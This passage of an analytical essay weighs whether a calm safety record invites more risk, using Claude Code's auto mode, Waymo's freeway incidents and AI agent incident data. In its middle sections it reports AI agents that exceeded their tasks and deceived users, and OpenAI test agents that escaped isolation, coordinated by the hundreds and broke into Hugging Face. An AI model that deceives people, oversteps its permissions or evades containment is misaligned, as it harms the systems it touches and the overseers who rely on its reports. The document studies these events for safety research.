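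These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so the rates across all sessions would be far lower. The comparison could also mislead if the safety systems flagged the two kinds of session at different rates. If they flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often, for example, the overall rate of harm would be the same in both. Users also chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer auto mode, whose business users complete about 25% more code changes. The experiment avoids self-selection, since the testers and the check faced the same commands, and its gap is much larger.

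Counting human approvals is a poor way to measure exposure, because many people approve without reading. Auto mode added oversight for people who had already turned off some or all requests for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off altogether, and by June almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands through automatically.

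The testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the automated check let through 116. With the check, users could therefore compensate by taking more risks, and their exposure to dangerous commands would have to rise almost eightfold before as many got through as with the testers. That margin is wide for ordinary mistakes but less reassuring for severe ones, because a single command among the 11% that the check missed could do more damage than all the others together. Willison accepts that automated checking is better than constant requests for approval, but he points to the 11% and worries more about prompt injection. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

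### Waymo's move to freeways

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, publishes unusually good safety data. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by an insurer-funded research institute, found an 81% reduction over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

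Waymo's comparison covers only city streets, because its cars have not driven enough freeway miles. The company began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to EVwire. A car at 65 miles an hour has almost five times the energy of the same car at 30, so the same mistake can do much more harm.

Waymo's cars soon had trouble with roadworks. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, describes six cases in April in which cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update, and began to resume freeway rides on 25 June.

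The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on another freeway. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

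These events show that a good record in one setting can be a poor guide to performance in another. They are weaker evidence that the good record caused the expansion. Waymo says it approves each software release through a separate safety assessment and later uses the crash record to check that process. It also says good results build confidence in the process as the service expands. The record probably made driving on freeways easier to justify, but Waymo would have wanted faster trips even after a mediocre year.

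California also acted before the construction-zone problem had caused a serious crash. Waymo says the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. NASA, by contrast, kept flying the shuttle despite O-ring damage. The June recall looks more like NASA's repeated fixes, because Waymo returned to the freeways with a remedy that proved inadequate.

### Has the AI record been calm?

By one measure, the record of AI agents has not been calm. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught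 them all.

The list covers only some of what went wrong. METR took 18 of the cases from its own tests, where it found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept only the most interesting. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models. A company that looks hard for bad behaviour and publishes what it finds will therefore appear worse than one that does neither. METR also warns that much more severe incidents may have escaped notice or gone unreported. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions.

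In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but according to an investigator's account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and 700 worked together on the attack. The investigator had expected a handful of separate escapes. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, groups the attack with cases that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported within a few weeks. In each case, a model acted against real systems without anyone's specific authorization.

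None of these incidents appears to have been a severe failure. In the comparison with finance, this corresponds to high volatility without a crisis. An investor with a value-at-risk limit would have to cut leverage in such conditions.

People increased their exposure anyway. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that show signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code's users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Auto mode became the default about a month after the Hugging Face break-in. This growth evidently did not require a calm record. The agents are useful, and companies that hold back may fall behind their competitors.

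Most users, however, may never have seen a serious failure. Suppose an agent fails seriously once in 10,000 sessions. A person who has used it for 750 sessions then has a 93% chance of never having seen a serious failure. Among 100,000 such people, about 93,000 would have seen none, although the group would have had about 7,500. If people rely more on their own experience than on published reports, as Malmendier and Nagel found with investors, most of them could become complacent even in a year full of alarming news.

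### Did alarm lead to caution?

Several companies and the US government became more cautious in the months after the break-in, though not always because of it. In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. OpenAI's head of safety said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The cancellation was a response to alarm about these test results rather than about the break-in. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

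On 29 September, President Trump and leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies later agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The timing suggests that the summer's incidents may have helped prompt these commitments, but it doesn't show how much. The commitments add scrutiny but may not reduce what AI systems are allowed to do.

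Anthropic's decision to slow down does not fit the pattern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. If so, Anthropic became more cautious without an accident, as a developer worried about the volatility paradox should. The effect may be small. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

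Waymo is the clearest case of alarm leading to caution, because the regulator named the incidents behind its order. Even there, the restriction applied only to freeways, and rides on city streets continued. OpenAI held back one model while people kept using its others. So far, alarms have mostly led to restrictions on the product that caused them, while overall use of AI has kept growing.

Quiet does not necessarily encourage risk-taking, because people may react strongly to a fright and hardly at all to its absence. The banks Adrian and Shin studied showed some of this asymmetry, since they responded more strongly to measured risk during the crisis than over the whole period.

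### What nobody has measured

A count of incidents means little without a measure of exposure. If incidents double while use triples, the rate of failure has fallen by a third, but the total harm may still have doubled. Even in road safety, where miles driven is an obvious measure, the data are incomplete. IIHS points out that companies with driverless cars have to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors do not, so outsiders cannot tell how often the competitors' cars crash per mile.

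AI agents have no agreed measure of use comparable to miles driven for cars. Hours of work would be a start, but an hour spent summarizing documents is not comparable to an hour with access to a company's payments. A useful record would include how many actions agents took, what they had permission to do, how many actions were irreversible, and whether anyone actually checked the work. Even developers lack much of this information. Anthropic cannot reliably link the separate requests that other companies' agents send to its models, or see whether a person reviews the results later.

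After the break-in, METR urged companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These steps would improve the count of failures but not the measure of exposure.

Testing the strong form would require following the same users over time. Researchers could compare equally experienced users whose agents had and had not recently failed badly, and measure how much freedom each group allowed afterwards. Chernenko and colleagues made a similar comparison between fund managers who had worked through the 1998 crisis and those who had not. Careless users probably have more failures, so the study should ideally use failures that users could not have prevented, such as those caused by a faulty software release. Anthropic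 already records approval settings and reviews some harmful sessions, so it may be able to run this study on users who have agreed to share their data.

The August change could help test the other half of the claim, that more freedom makes failures worse. It gave many people a more independent agent regardless of their own record, but didn't affect those who had already chosen their own settings. Comparing the two groups before and after 14 August would show what happened to ordinary failures. Severe failures are probably too rare to test this way, even with millions of sessions.
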